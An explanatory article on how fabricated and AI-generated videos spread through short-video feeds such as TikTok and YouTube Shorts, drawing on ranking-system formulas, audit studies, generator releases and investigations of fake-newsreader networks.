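# Fabricated videos in short-video feeds: how they spread, how viewers judge them, and what is known about older audiences

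## Short-video feeds and the kinds of fabricated video they carry

A short-video feed is an endless series of short clips that play automatically, most of them from accounts the viewer does not follow. TikTok, YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and the Chinese apps Douyin and Kuaishou all offer one. Some of the clips are fabricated videos, which show something that did not happen as shown and present it as real. The maker may have generated the scene with AI, staged it with actors, edited a recording, or put a new caption on footage of another event.

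In an ordinary minute, a viewer of such a feed might see three clips. In the first, a goat stands on the roof of a parked car while the owner laughs and films it. In the second, brown water rushes down a shopping street and a man behind the camera shouts, but a video generator produced the whole scene, including the shouting, from a typed description. The third shows a crowd running from a collapsing building under the caption "happening now", although the building collapsed four years ago in another country. All three clips fill the same upright screen and have the same shaky, hand-held look, and the viewer watches each for about twenty seconds.

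### What sets the feed apart

Someone who sees a friend's post about a flood knows whether the friend lives nearby and whether he tends to exaggerate. A stranger's clip comes with only a username and a caption, and a stranger who wants to deceive viewers can make up both.

People who search for something have some idea of what an answer should look like, and they can compare several results. In a short-video feed, viewers don't need to enter a query. A ranking system, the software that scores candidate clips for each viewer, picks the next one, and it plays automatically. Viewers decide whether to keep watching, but they can scroll all evening without considering whether any of the clips are real.

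Li, Ai and Hassan (2025), in *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms*, reviewed 296 papers on false and misleading video and drew much the same contrast between people on long-form sites, who often go looking for information, and people on short-form apps, who tend to take in whatever appears as they scroll. They also list recovering context from brief clips as an obstacle for researchers. Researchers can pause, replay and look things up, but a viewer would have to leave the feed to do the same.

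Short-video feeds also have no natural stopping point, unlike a newspaper or a day's posts from friends. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that the head of OpenAI opened TikTok as research for his company's own video app, scrolled for three hours one Saturday, and called himself "addicted". One executive's anecdote is weak evidence about other people, but at twenty seconds a clip, three hours of scrolling is 540 clips, and a viewer could wonder whether each one was real.

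No two viewers get the same run of clips. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), an investigation for the research group AI Forensics, covers search results on TikTok and Instagram rather than feeds, because feeds depend so heavily on each user's behaviour. A person who lingers on AI-generated clips will get more of them, and a person who avoids them will probably get fewer. Two viewers can therefore honestly hold opposite opinions about how much of TikTok is fake.

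Research has been slow to cover short-form video. TikTok dates from 2017, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels from 2020, and Facebook Reels from 2021, yet only 27% of the papers that Li and colleagues reviewed looked at the format, while nearly half dealt with ordinary YouTube. Their search stopped at the end of 2024, a few months before the first generators appeared that could produce a plausible street scene with speech.

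### The kinds of fabricated video

Most people now picture wholly generated scenes when they hear "fake video". The maker types a description and a model produces every frame. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) identifies fake amateur footage of natural disasters and distorted versions of historical events as established genres. An AI-generated video is a clip in which a generative model produced all or most of the images, and many such videos deceive nobody. Li and Banks describe one that presumably fooled none of its viewers, a one-minute story in which a ginger cat saves up for a ring, only for his wife to leave him for a rich white cat with a luxury car. It has 186.5 million views.

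The cat is an example of what people call AI slop, which is cheap, mass-produced AI-generated content made to collect views. Much of it makes no factual claim. Li and Banks trace the word "slop" to around 1400, when it meant waste. It later meant animal feed, and in the 2010s users of the forum 4chan applied it to films they thought lazy. The Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense in June 2025. People who use the term disagree about what it covers, but cheapness and volume are near the centre of its meaning. The cat is slop but not a fabricated video, whereas mass-produced clips of a faked flood are both.

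Other makers start from a real recording and alter it. In October 2026, *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage* (Dupré, 2026) described TikTok clips in which police officers appear to kiss and grope the people they are arresting. The arrests are real, and the footage seems to come from reality television, but the kissing and groping are fabricated. Copyleaks, the company that found the clips, noticed that the makers had spliced each altered scene onto the front of a longer, genuine arrest video, apparently to get people to watch to the end. This also gives viewers who recognise the programme, or who see that the rest of the arrest looks authentic, a reason to trust the altered scene.

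Clips like these are deepfakes, a word with a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow, older sense, which Stanusch and colleagues use, somebody has put one person's face or body onto existing footage, or changed a recording to fit different audio. In the wide sense, a deepfake is any AI-generated or manipulated media that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This is close to the wording of the EU's Digital Services Act, which asks very large platforms to mark such material prominently. The wide sense is more useful now that a generator can produce a video of a politician without existing footage, but it still leaves gaps. For example, a generated flood in a town that does not exist resembles no existing place, so it may not count as a deepfake, although with the caption "my street this morning" it is certainly a fabricated video.

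Synthetic presenters are generated people who face the camera and read a script. The visuals hardly matter beyond giving the words a face and an air of authority. Stanusch and colleagues mention accounts that reanimate murdered children to narrate their own deaths as true-crime entertainment. A more everyday example would be a generated man with a white coat and stethoscope recommending a supplement. A presenter may also appear with a copied news logo, which Li and colleagues would class as "imposter content", video that imitates the look of a credible source.

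People can fabricate a video without AI by staging a scene and presenting it as unplanned. Suppose a young man drops his wallet on camera and a homeless stranger runs after him to return it. If the two are friends who rehearsed the scene, and the caption calls it a spontaneous act of kindness, the clip is fabricated even though the footage is unaltered. The pretence is often made in a caption or hashtag, or only through the acting. Comedy sketches are also staged, but they differ because they don't pretend to be unplanned.

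The easiest method is to download old footage and relabel it as a new event. *AI's latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement* (Vargas, July 2026) reported on disaster videos from Venezuela and China, some of them AI-generated and some recycled. Viewers who look for signs of AI generation, such as melted fingers and garbled shop signs, will not find them in the recycled clips, which show a real but different disaster. In the papers Li and colleagues reviewed, the two types of misleading video that appear most often are relabelled footage, which they call "false context", and true material selectively edited or framed to mislead.

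### Generated, deceptive, false

Asking whether a video is fake combines at least three questions that people tend to treat as one: whether AI generated the clip, whether it deceives the viewer about what happened, and whether the claims in it are true. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

| Clip | Did AI generate it? | Does it deceive about what happened? | Are its claims true? |
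|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon cat saga, labelled as AI | Yes | No | It makes none |
| Generated doctor, no label, correct advice | Yes | Yes: no such doctor spoke | Yes |
| Real doctor, false advice | No | No | No |
| Old flood with today's date in the caption | No | Yes | No |

False or misleading claims are misinformation, whoever makes them and whether or not they mean to deceive, though many writers use "disinformation" for deliberate cases. The real doctor who gives false advice is therefore spreading misinformation in an authentic video, which a detector of AI-generated pictures would correctly not flag. The video of the generated doctor is fabricated, but its medical content is sound.

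A generated doctor who gives correct advice still leaves viewers believing that a qualified person gave it. This seems harmless in a single clip, since a viewer who drinks more water in a heatwave is no worse off for having heard the advice from a synthetic face. But the viewer will probably extend some of that trust to the next clip from the same account, where the script may be selling something and no doctor's reputation or licence is at stake if it is wrong.

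A label changes the answer in the second column but not the first. Without one, viewers can still tell that a cartoon cat is a cartoon, but they may mistake a photorealistic parody of a president for real footage. Li and colleagues point out that satire often works because its first audience knows the joke, and that it becomes misinformation when someone reshares it without the cues that mark it as satire. The answer in the second column can therefore change as a clip spreads, even if the clip itself is not edited.

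It also helps to keep these questions apart when reading the research, because studies use "misleading video" to mean different things. Of the 296 papers in the survey by Li and colleagues, 142 are systematic assessments of medical videos, in which health professionals score the quality of the information. Those papers help establish whether the claims are true, but they don't test whether viewers would notice a generated doctor. Much of the work on automatic detection has a similar limit. Several teams have trained and tested "fake video" detectors on FakeSV, a collection of 3,654 videos from Chinese platforms. It covers misleading framing, false context and manipulated footage, but the survey does not list wholly fabricated scenes among its contents. A detector's good score on FakeSV is therefore no evidence that software, let alone a person, can spot the output of a 2026 generator.

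An authenticity judgement is a viewer's decision about whether a clip records something real. It differs from believing what the clip claims, and a viewer can get either one right and the other wrong.

### The generators of 2025 and 2026

Staging and relabelling are as old as video. The supply of fabricated video changed when generators began to produce clips, complete with sound, that pass for phone footage. OpenAI showed its first Sora model in February 2024. In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which Google's *The latest AI news we announced in May* (2025) describes as the first video generator with built-in sound effects, background noise and dialogue. Before that, someone faking a video of a flood had to find or record the sounds of water and shouting separately and fit them to the picture. Google later added Veo 3 to YouTube Shorts, so people could generate a clip and share it with strangers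 in the same app.

OpenAI built its own feed. On 30 September 2025 it released the Sora 2 model, also with synchronised dialogue and sound effects, and a Sora app for making and sharing the results, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that the company wanted the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos attract on TikTok, YouTube and Meta's apps. Users could let anyone on the app generate video of them. The app passed a million downloads in about a week and a half, faster than ChatGPT had, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). Deepfakes of living and dead celebrities appeared immediately, and the families of Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr. were among those who objected. OpenAI then barred celebrity likenesses without express consent, and the app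 lost some of the public's interest as a result.

Li and Banks call Sora 2 "now-defunct", which is correct for the app. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed it to the company's narrowing focus and Sora's heavy use of computing power. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. Closing the app did not remove copies that people had already posted elsewhere.

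The model itself may return in another form. In October, The Information reported a plan to revive it in *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. According to the summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划"复活"Sora*, OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to a start-up that would sell it to film-makers as a professional tool. The film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former finance chief of Dropbox had founded the start-up a few months earlier. The two sides had not settled terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. The plan did not include bringing back the app.

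Video generators remained readily available after Sora closed. On 5 November 2026 Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, describes as a fast, cheaper generator that makes clips of up to 15 seconds. The previous limit was ten seconds, and 15 is long enough for a feed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026) gives the price as $0.07 per second at 720p resolution, 30% less than before, so a full-length clip costs $1.05. The model accepts a photograph of a person and an audio prompt, and Google says it can keep the face consistent across camera angles and match the lips to the speech, which is most of what a synthetic presenter requires. Users can change details such as the lighting by describing the edit in plain words, without generating the clip again. Every clip carries an invisible watermark. The Gemini app initially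 offers the model only to subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan, but Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, notes that non-paying users can try some of its features in two other Google products, Flow and Google Vids.

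## How a feed chooses the next video

A video appears in a viewer's feed only if a ranking system selects it. The philosopher Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes these systems as a way of allocating attention, because users upload far more than anyone has time to watch. The same software scores fabricated videos, which compete with all the others for that attention.

### From millions of clips to one

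Brown divides the process into four stages, following a 2022 description by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. The first is moderation, in which software removes or flags clips that seem to break the platform's rules. Fabricated videos often pass this stage easily, since a generated video of a dog rescue, for example, contains nothing that a filter for nudity or gore would detect.

Millions of clips may remain, and the system cuts them down to about 500 that this viewer might want. This step has to be quick and fairly crude, because scoring every clip carefully for every viewer would take too much computing.

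The system then predicts how the viewer would react to each of the 500 and turns the predictions into a score. It bases them on what other people did, not on whether the event in the clip happened. In a summary Brown cites, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that most social media systems try to work out how similar users engaged with similar posts. Age, location, language and social connections help establish who is similar, but viewing history matters most.

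Finally, the system adjusts the order of the whole list. If the five best-scoring clips all come from one creator, it may spread them out, since variety tends to keep people engaged for longer. Spacing clips by creator would do little to separate near-identical rescue videos that one person posts from ten accounts, but a rule that compared the images might.

The viewer watches the winning clip or swipes it away, and the reaction feeds into the next round of predictions.

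### Watching as a signal

Unlike likes, comments and shares, watch time doesn't depend on a viewer's choice to respond, and a viewer who does nothing produces the most. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, call watch time implicit feedback because it requires no active participation.

Watch time is also ambiguous. Suppose three people each spend 14 seconds on a video of a man pulling a dog out of a river. The first is moved, the second is checking whether the dog's legs bend the right way, and the third has put the phone down to stir a pan. The system records the same watch time for all three. A more elaborate system could use other clues, such as replays, but a suspicious viewer is at least as likely to replay the clip as one who was moved by it.

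Brown makes the related complaint that behaviour is a poor guide to what people would want on reflection. Someone who keeps watching arrest videos while trying to give them up provides the system with plenty of evidence of the habit but no evidence that they want to stop.

Platforms rely on watch time to choose the next video. In a public explanation of its feed in June 2020, TikTok gave finishing a longer video as an example of a strong sign of interest. On YouTube, watch time has replaced clicks as a dominant signal, according to *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025).

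### The score, with an example

In general form, the calculation is:

score = sum of (predicted probability of each action × its weight) + weight × expected watch time

The weights reflect how much the platform values each reaction. In the simplified version that Brown reproduces from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3, a share 10 and expected viewing time 4. These figures are illustrative and are not any company's settings. In December 2021, The New York Times published a formula of the same form from a leaked TikTok document. It had terms for likes, comments, plays and playing time, with letters in place of numerical weights. The formula is now five years old, and the document describes it as highly simplified.

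The numbers in this example are all invented. A like is worth 10 points, a comment 20, and each second of expected watching 1. The system is choosing between a video of a real animal rescue and a fabricated one.

| Clip | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Expected watch time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rescue | 0.04 | 0.005 | 9 seconds | 0.4 + 0.1 + 9 = 9.5 |
| Fabricated rescue | 0.06 | 0.02 | 14 seconds | 0.6 + 0.4 + 14 = 15.0 |

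The fabricated clip scores 5.5 points higher than the real one, and 5 of those points come from the extra seconds. A maker might gain those seconds by adding suspense, for example by having the dog slip underwater just before the hand reaches it. Someone filming a real rescue can't choose what happens, and the camera often misses the best part.

If many viewers notice that the clip is fabricated and comment "this is AI", the chance of a comment rises from 0.02 to 0.05. The formula counts comments regardless of their content, so the score rises from 15.0 to 15.6. If the argument also brings people back to look for the glitch, and expected watch time rises to 16 seconds, the score reaches 17.6.

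The accusation could also drive people away. If half the viewers now recognise the clip as fake and leave after three seconds, while the other half still watch for 14, expected watch time falls to 8.5 seconds. The score drops sharply to 10.1, but it is still higher than the real rescue's. Under these weights, viewers who want a fake to rank lower would do better to swipe away at once without commenting, though this leaves the next viewer without a warning.

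Thorburn, Bengani and Stray write that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement", the usual word for watching, liking, commenting and sharing taken together. Their formula also subtracts 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability that the item is low-quality news, and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. Other software estimates those probabilities from the content and the account.

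How much a penalty helps depends on the software's estimate of how likely a clip is to be deceptive. In the invented example, a penalty could equal 10 times that probability. If the estimate for the fabricated rescue were 0.3, its score would fall from 15.0 to 12.0, and it would still rank above the real rescue. The estimate would have to exceed 0.55 for the real rescue to rank higher, assuming the real one received no penalty. The three penalties in the published illustration might not apply to the fabricated clip at all, because the account could belong to a real person, the clip isn't news, and the caption "dog saved from river" isn't sensational.

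### New clips and trial audiences

The predictions are weakest for a clip that nobody has watched yet. The system can compare the clip's pictures, sound and caption with those of older clips, but it has no data on how viewers react to it. So a platform has to try new clips on a small audience. The system can then show a clip to more people if those viewers keep watching, or stop showing it if they swipe away.

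TikTok said in its 2020 explanation that neither an account's follower count nor its earlier successes were direct factors in recommendations. This can help an unknown musician find an audience, but it can also help someone who opens a new account to post fake flood videos.

Results from small trials can vary a lot by chance. In a hypothetical first audience of 300 people, a rise in the comment rate from 0.02 to 0.05 means nine more people commenting. A fact-checker's correction will usually arrive long after such a trial has ended.

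Trials also favour people who can post many clips and let most of them fail. A hundred full-length clips from Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash cost $105 at November 2026 prices. Their maker can post them all, see which one holds an audience, and then generate a hundred variations on it. Someone who filmed a real dog rescue has only that clip to post. Even if the system treated every clip equally, fabrications would have more chances to succeed because their makers can cheaply post many more of them.

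### TikTok's new owners in the United States

A new joint venture took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. ByteDance, the Chinese company that built the app, kept 19.9% of the venture. Three managing investors, Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX, together hold 45%.

The venture licensed a copy of ByteDance's ranking system, and ByteDance still owns the underlying intellectual property, according to Legis1's summary of an analysis by the Congressional Research Service. The venture promised to retrain the system on US user data. Retraining keeps the software's design and recalculates the numbers it has learned from people's behaviour. The system will run in Oracle's American cloud, according to an announcement on Silver Lake's website.

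In a letter of 6 March, the venture's general counsel described the retraining as under way. The letter is the main evidence on this point in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), the opinion in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in July that federal employees could have the app on their work phones. The opinion interprets a statute and relies on the company's account without testing what the feed shows.

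Markey (2026), a US senator, had written to the venture on 29 May to ask whether the retraining covered the whole recommendation system or only parts of it, whether it used records of behaviour or just profile information, and when it would finish.

The American system has therefore probably changed, but it is unknown how much or in which direction. New training data could change which clips people see even if every weight in the formula stayed the same, and could make the American feed increasingly different from the one in other countries. The TikTok audits described below all collected their data before the March letter, so they can't show how the system has changed.

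### How fast TikTok picks up an interest

Outsiders can't inspect the weights a feed uses to choose videos, so researchers run sock-puppet audits, in which they set up artificial accounts with fixed habits and record what the platform shows each account.

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran 42 such accounts in the United States between June and August 2024. Some were assigned an interest in gaming, some in food and some in both. A language model used each clip's description and hashtags to classify whether it matched the account's interest. The account liked matching clips, rewatched them up to three times and followed their creators, but skipped other clips after 5–10% of the running time. Most accounts ran for about a week and were shown around 3,000 clips.

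The researchers then looked for the point at which matching clips suddenly became more common. On average, this happened after 66 clips for gaming accounts, 93 for accounts with two interests and 140 for food accounts. They estimate that 200 clips take about an hour and a half, so the change took about half an hour for the gaming accounts and a little over an hour for the food accounts.

The effect was large as well as quick. Over the whole run, 67.4% of the clips shown to gaming accounts were about gaming, and 52.3% of those shown to food accounts were about food. In the first five gaming runs, food made up between 2.3% and 3.6% of the clips, but this is an imperfect comparison because those accounts were actively skipping food. The team wanted to use accounts with no interests as a neutral baseline, but TikTok removed them.

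As the feed narrowed toward an interest, its clips had fewer likes and ran longer. The accounts shown the most matching clips were also shown the fewest new hashtags, with a nearly perfect inverse correlation (−0.92) among gaming accounts. Even in the most extreme condition, roughly a third of the feed remained off-topic. Someone who lingers on generated rescue videos would probably see many more of them within an evening, along with videos on other subjects.

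Actions in an app can also steer its feed towards harmful subjects. For *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built software that learned by trial and error which actions would steer TikTok's Android app towards a chosen subject and mood. When the software was used, the app served twice as much negative mental-health content as in a control run.

### Polarising topics

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) found that how strongly the feed adapts to an interest varies widely by subject, so its response to gaming may not be typical. The researchers ran 68 American accounts, 64 in September 2025 and four in January 2026. The subjects were flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. Each account first searched TikTok for its assigned subject and watched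 at least 25 clips on it. It then spent up to an hour a day in the main feed, watching, liking and bookmarking whatever matched the subject. The September accounts did this for 15 days.

Half of the September accounts began with an equal number of cooking clips and clips on a polarising subject. Clips on these two subjects soon filled about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of them were about cooking. After three days the researchers gave the accounts another 25 clips on the polarising subject, which hardly changed the feeds.

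The other half of the accounts searched only for the polarising subject, although they still watched cooking videos when these came up. There were eight accounts for each subject. Over the 15 days, the feed showed the climate accounts a total of 6 climate clips, the vaccine accounts 126 vaccine clips, the flat-earth accounts 735 flat-earth clips and the politics accounts 5,117 political clips. For the politics accounts, political clips outnumbered cooking clips throughout.

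Popularity may explain part of this, but the leading hashtags for vaccines and for US politics each had 20–30 million uses, and the feed treated the two subjects quite differently. TikTok may be holding back subjects that attract misinformation. If so, it is also holding back videos that correct the misinformation, since accounts that started with videos debunking the flat earth saw an average of only 8 clips on the subject.

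The four accounts from January 2026 watched both left-leaning and right-leaning political clips. TikTok showed them mostly left-leaning ones, and that share rose slightly as the days passed, whereas some earlier audits had found a push to the right. The sample is very small, and Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that American news at the time may have affected the result.

This audit covered particular subjects, such as vaccines and the flat earth, but fabricated videos can be about anything. Nothing in the audit suggests that the feed would hold back a generated puppy rescue, which is more like a cooking clip than an argument about vaccines. The politics result is more worrying, because the feed supplied many political videos to anyone who showed an interest, and a fabricated arrest or rally would fall under that subject.

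### Watch time on YouTube Shorts

Most of these TikTok accounts also liked, followed or bookmarked, so the effect of watching alone is hard to isolate. Dagtas and colleagues varied only the viewing time on YouTube Shorts. They started with 1,000 videos on each of four geopolitical subjects and followed a chain of 50 recommendations from each video twice, for a total of 400,000 recommendations. The browser left every video after 3 seconds on the first pass. On the second, it stayed for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant a language model judged the title to be.

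The same model scored each title from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (highly relevant). The table gives the cumulative score along the chain.

| Subject | 3 seconds on every clip | Longer on relevant clips |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 8.10 | 15.92 |
| China in general | 5.14 | 12.88 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 6.82 | 8.45 |
| South China Sea dispute | 5.06 | 5.75 |

Lingering on videos about a subject roughly doubled the relevance of the videos that followed for the two broad subjects, but barely changed it for the South China Sea. Geopolitics still did not dominate the feed, since the average video's relevance score rarely exceeded 0.35 out of 2.

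Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, seem to contradict this. They collected 685,842 videos, including chains of recommendations that started from clips about the South China Sea and Taiwan's 2024 election. Relevance fell almost to zero at the first recommendation, and entertainment videos replaced the original topic. This happened whether the browser had watched for 3 seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute. They concluded that watch time makes no meaningful difference to relevance for politically sensitive content.

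The experiments' different designs probably explain much of the disagreement. Cakmak and colleagues gave every clip in a chain the same viewing time, which showed no preference for one clip over another. In the other experiment, the browser stayed longer on some clips than on others, and a ranking system can use that difference. On the topic of the South China Sea, viewing time mattered little in both experiments. Each chain began in a fresh browser without a login, so neither experiment shows what Shorts would recommend after months of someone's viewing.

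### Audits age quickly

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier TikTok audits, chiefly those by Boeker and Urman in 2022 and Vombatkere and colleagues in 2024. The published code for the 2022 audit was incomplete, and the link to the code for the 2024 audit did not work. TikTok had also changed since those audits. About one in four items in the feed was now an advertisement, and about one in 20 was a livestream.

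The researchers ran their accounts in pairs in January and February 2025. One account in each pair followed a plain routine, and the other did one thing differently, such as liking certain clips, following creators or watching for longer. Each account was due to watch 250 clips in each of four sessions.

In the older audits, following a creator had the strongest effect on the feed, and watching mattered about as much as liking. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching now had the strongest effect and following came second. Boeker and Urman had found that watching more than 75% of a clip made little further difference. In the new runs, watching a clip to the end or even twice had only a modest effect, but watching it four times had a strong one.

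This looks like evidence that TikTok has come to rely more on watch time, but likes may have seemed weak only because the ranking system never received most of them. When the researchers requested the accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost complete, while most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website.

The choice of measure also affected how different the feeds appeared. Feeds in different countries looked vastly different when the team compared the share of hashtags that clips had in common. When the team instead counted clips as matching if they shared at least one hashtag, feeds in different countries were about 65% similar, compared with 80–90% for accounts in the same country.

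Even accounts that behaved identically got different feeds. Their average hashtag similarity was only 10%, compared with 35% in Boeker and Urman's audit, so one account's feed is a poor guide to another's. But when Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their own tests shortly afterwards, they reached the same conclusions. They question how long findings last, and an audit from 2022 is better read as a record of the app at that time than as a description of the app today.

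Comparing percentages across studies is unwise for the same reason. In the replication, about 36% of clips matched the accounts' interests, compared with the 52–67% that Baumann and colleagues reported. But the accounts in Baumann's study combined liking, replaying and following, and did so for three times as many clips, so the gap is weak evidence that TikTok became less responsive between 2024 and 2025.

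### What artificial accounts can't show

An artificial account programmed to favor food videos responds to every one in the same way, however many it is shown. Real people abandon most TikTok videos before the end, according to research on donated viewing histories that Mosnar and colleagues cite. They also change their minds, fall asleep while videos play, or let a child use the phone. The speeds in these audits are therefore best read as how fast TikTok can adapt a feed when it gets a clear, consistent signal. A real person's feed might take longer to settle, or it might settle faster because the person has contacts and an established history that a new account lacks.

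The audit accounts also have no beliefs or reactions, so an audit can show that a feed displayed a clip, but not whether anyone trusted it, laughed at it or shared it. Because audits observe only the feed's output, they can't easily separate the effect of the ranking system from that of supply. If vaccine clips disappear from a feed, moderators may have removed them, the candidate stage may not have selected them, or people may have posted fewer that week.

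Donated histories from real users solve some of these problems because they record natural behaviour. But researchers can't repeat the same evening of viewing with one habit changed, so it is harder to tell what caused what.

A more basic gap is that the researchers who ran these audits did not record whether a clip was real or fabricated. They sorted clips by subject, stance or mood, mostly from titles, hashtags and transcripts. An account set up to like food videos would press like on a generated cake as readily as on a real one.

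## Where fabricated videos come from and how much of the feed they fill

Most of the AI-generated clips that researchers find on TikTok come from accounts that post almost nothing else. In their June 2025 study of search results, Stanusch and colleagues found 140 different TikTok videos with AI-generated pictures. Of these, 121 came from accounts whose ten latest posts were all AI-generated, and nine came from accounts that mainly post ordinary video.

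The researchers call these producers "agentic AI accounts", after AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The name slightly overstates the evidence, since a person could make ten AI clips in a row by hand. The accounts all post many clips and wait for one to spread, which the researchers compare to opening a combination lock by trying every number.

### What a clip costs

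Software can now do every step of making a fabricated video. A language model writes the script, and other programs synthesise the voice, generate the pictures and edit the result. Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, described this process on television in April 2026 (NUS School of Computing, *AI-generated misinformation targets Singapore*, 2026).

For *Agentic AI Accounts* (2025), Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues followed 354 of these accounts on TikTok from 13 August to 13 September 2025. To find them, the team opened a new account, watched AI-generated clips to the end and skipped everything else within five seconds, so that the feed filled with AI content. This is a good way to find such accounts, but it can't show how common they are.

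About two-thirds of the accounts were created in 2025, and about two-thirds used a single format with slight variations. According to the report's summary, the accounts published 43,798 posts during the month of monitoring, but the detailed results place only 9,898 of them in that month. During the month, 123 accounts posted nothing and one posted 374 times.

The table shows four of the ten busiest accounts. The last column is a rough estimate that prices every clip at $1.20, which was the cost of eight seconds from the fast version of Google's Veo 3. The makers may have used cheaper tools or free trials.

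| Usual content | Posts in the month | Average views per post | Posts with over 10,000 views | Generating cost per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous slop | 144 | 70,474 | 38 | 2 cents |
| Fake news reports | 374 | 23,411 | 99 | 5 cents |
| Social situations | 186 | 2,442 | 6 | 49 cents |
| Fantasy scenes and women's bodies | 187 | 1,289 | 1 | 93 cents |

The account in the first row had about 10.1 million views in total. Its 106 posts with 10,000 views or fewer contributed at most 1.06 million of them. The other 38 posts therefore drew roughly nine-tenths of the views, and the maker didn't need to know in advance which posts those would be.

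Posting a lot is not enough to draw a large audience, though. The account in the last row made 187 attempts and had one modest success. None of the ten busiest accounts was among the ten most viewed, and the correlation between posts and views was only 0.20. A maker still has to find a format that people will watch, and cheap clips mainly make that search less expensive.

That cost has since fallen further. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs less than half as much per second as the Veo version used in this estimate.

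### How makers earn money

Platforms pay some creators directly, but many of these accounts don't qualify. In the monitored group, 129 accounts had enough followers for TikTok's Creator Rewards Program, but only 13% of their posts met its other conditions. If 13% of the views of the fake-news account in the table had earned money, the account would have needed about 39 cents per thousand paid views to cover the cost of generating its clips.

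Indicator's *101 tiktok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions* covers accounts that imitated news outlets and had a combined 5.5 million followers. A recognisable logo helped because it could make people stay on a video for three seconds, the minimum for a view that might count towards payment.

Makers can also earn money by selling products. Stanusch and colleagues found accounts promoting questionable health supplements, AI-made merchandise, AI tools and courses. Some accounts imitated human influencers, possibly to attract sponsors. Those selling courses and tools to people who hope to make a living from such videos have an incentive to exaggerate how well it pays.

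Fraud needs far fewer viewers to be profitable. One victim's $500 loss would cover the cost of more than 400 clips at $1.20 each, even if TikTok paid the maker nothing. Tung warns in *Fabricating Political Upheaval in Singapore*, from NUS School of Computing, that some fabricated news videos may conceal deceptive schemes.

Fabricated videos can also be made without generated images. The Star's *‘Are you single, old man?’* (2025) describes a TikTok account that stitched together dozens of unrelated clips and added a synthetic voice to tell a made-up story about a terrorist attack on Mumbai, in which over nine hours passed before India's special forces reacted. The video drew more than 700,000 views.

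Other producers promote a politician. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) reports that The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts sharing AI-generated posts in support of Donald Trump's movement. Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and Trump reposted material from at least one. It is unclear from the posts alone whether their makers wanted votes, money or both, since a popular political avatar can attract an audience for advertising.

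### A network of false newsreaders

The Singaporean broadcaster Channel NewsAsia (CNA) examined at least 30 TikTok accounts for its investigation *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok*, published on 13 July 2026. The accounts posted more than 550 videos in Mandarin between October 2025 and June 2026, almost all of them showing an attractive woman reading the news. In 98% of the videos, the makers had generated the woman with AI, altered her image or copied it from elsewhere. About 500 of the videos (nearly 90%) made false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia. In total, the videos drew more than 3 million views.

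The videos' boldest fabrication was a meeting at which Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, begged China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that would bypass Singapore's port, and they refused.

More often, the makers started from something true. China's Hainan Free Trade Port became fully operational in December 2025, and the videos presented this as a sign that Singapore's port would soon collapse. They also cited the closure of an ExxonMobil plant as proof of Singapore's decline. Singapore has been China's largest foreign investor since 2013, and the videos used this to argue that the country had prospered by aligning itself with China and that others should do the same. The videos about Malaysia blamed its supposedly slow development on policies that disadvantage ethnic Chinese citizens.

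The accounts reused scripts, voices and faces and posted at similar times, according to Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026), which summarises the investigation. A viewer who hears the same claim from three different women might reasonably think three people reached the same conclusion.

The network was small by TikTok's standards. Its misleading videos averaged about 6,000 views each, and each account posted about twice a month. The fake-news account in the table above posted 374 times in one month and averaged nearly four times as many views per video. The Singapore network stood out for its number of apparent speakers.

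Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, thinks the aim was to make certain ideas feel familiar rather than convince anyone outright. He also cautions that view counts measure reach, not whether anyone changed their mind.

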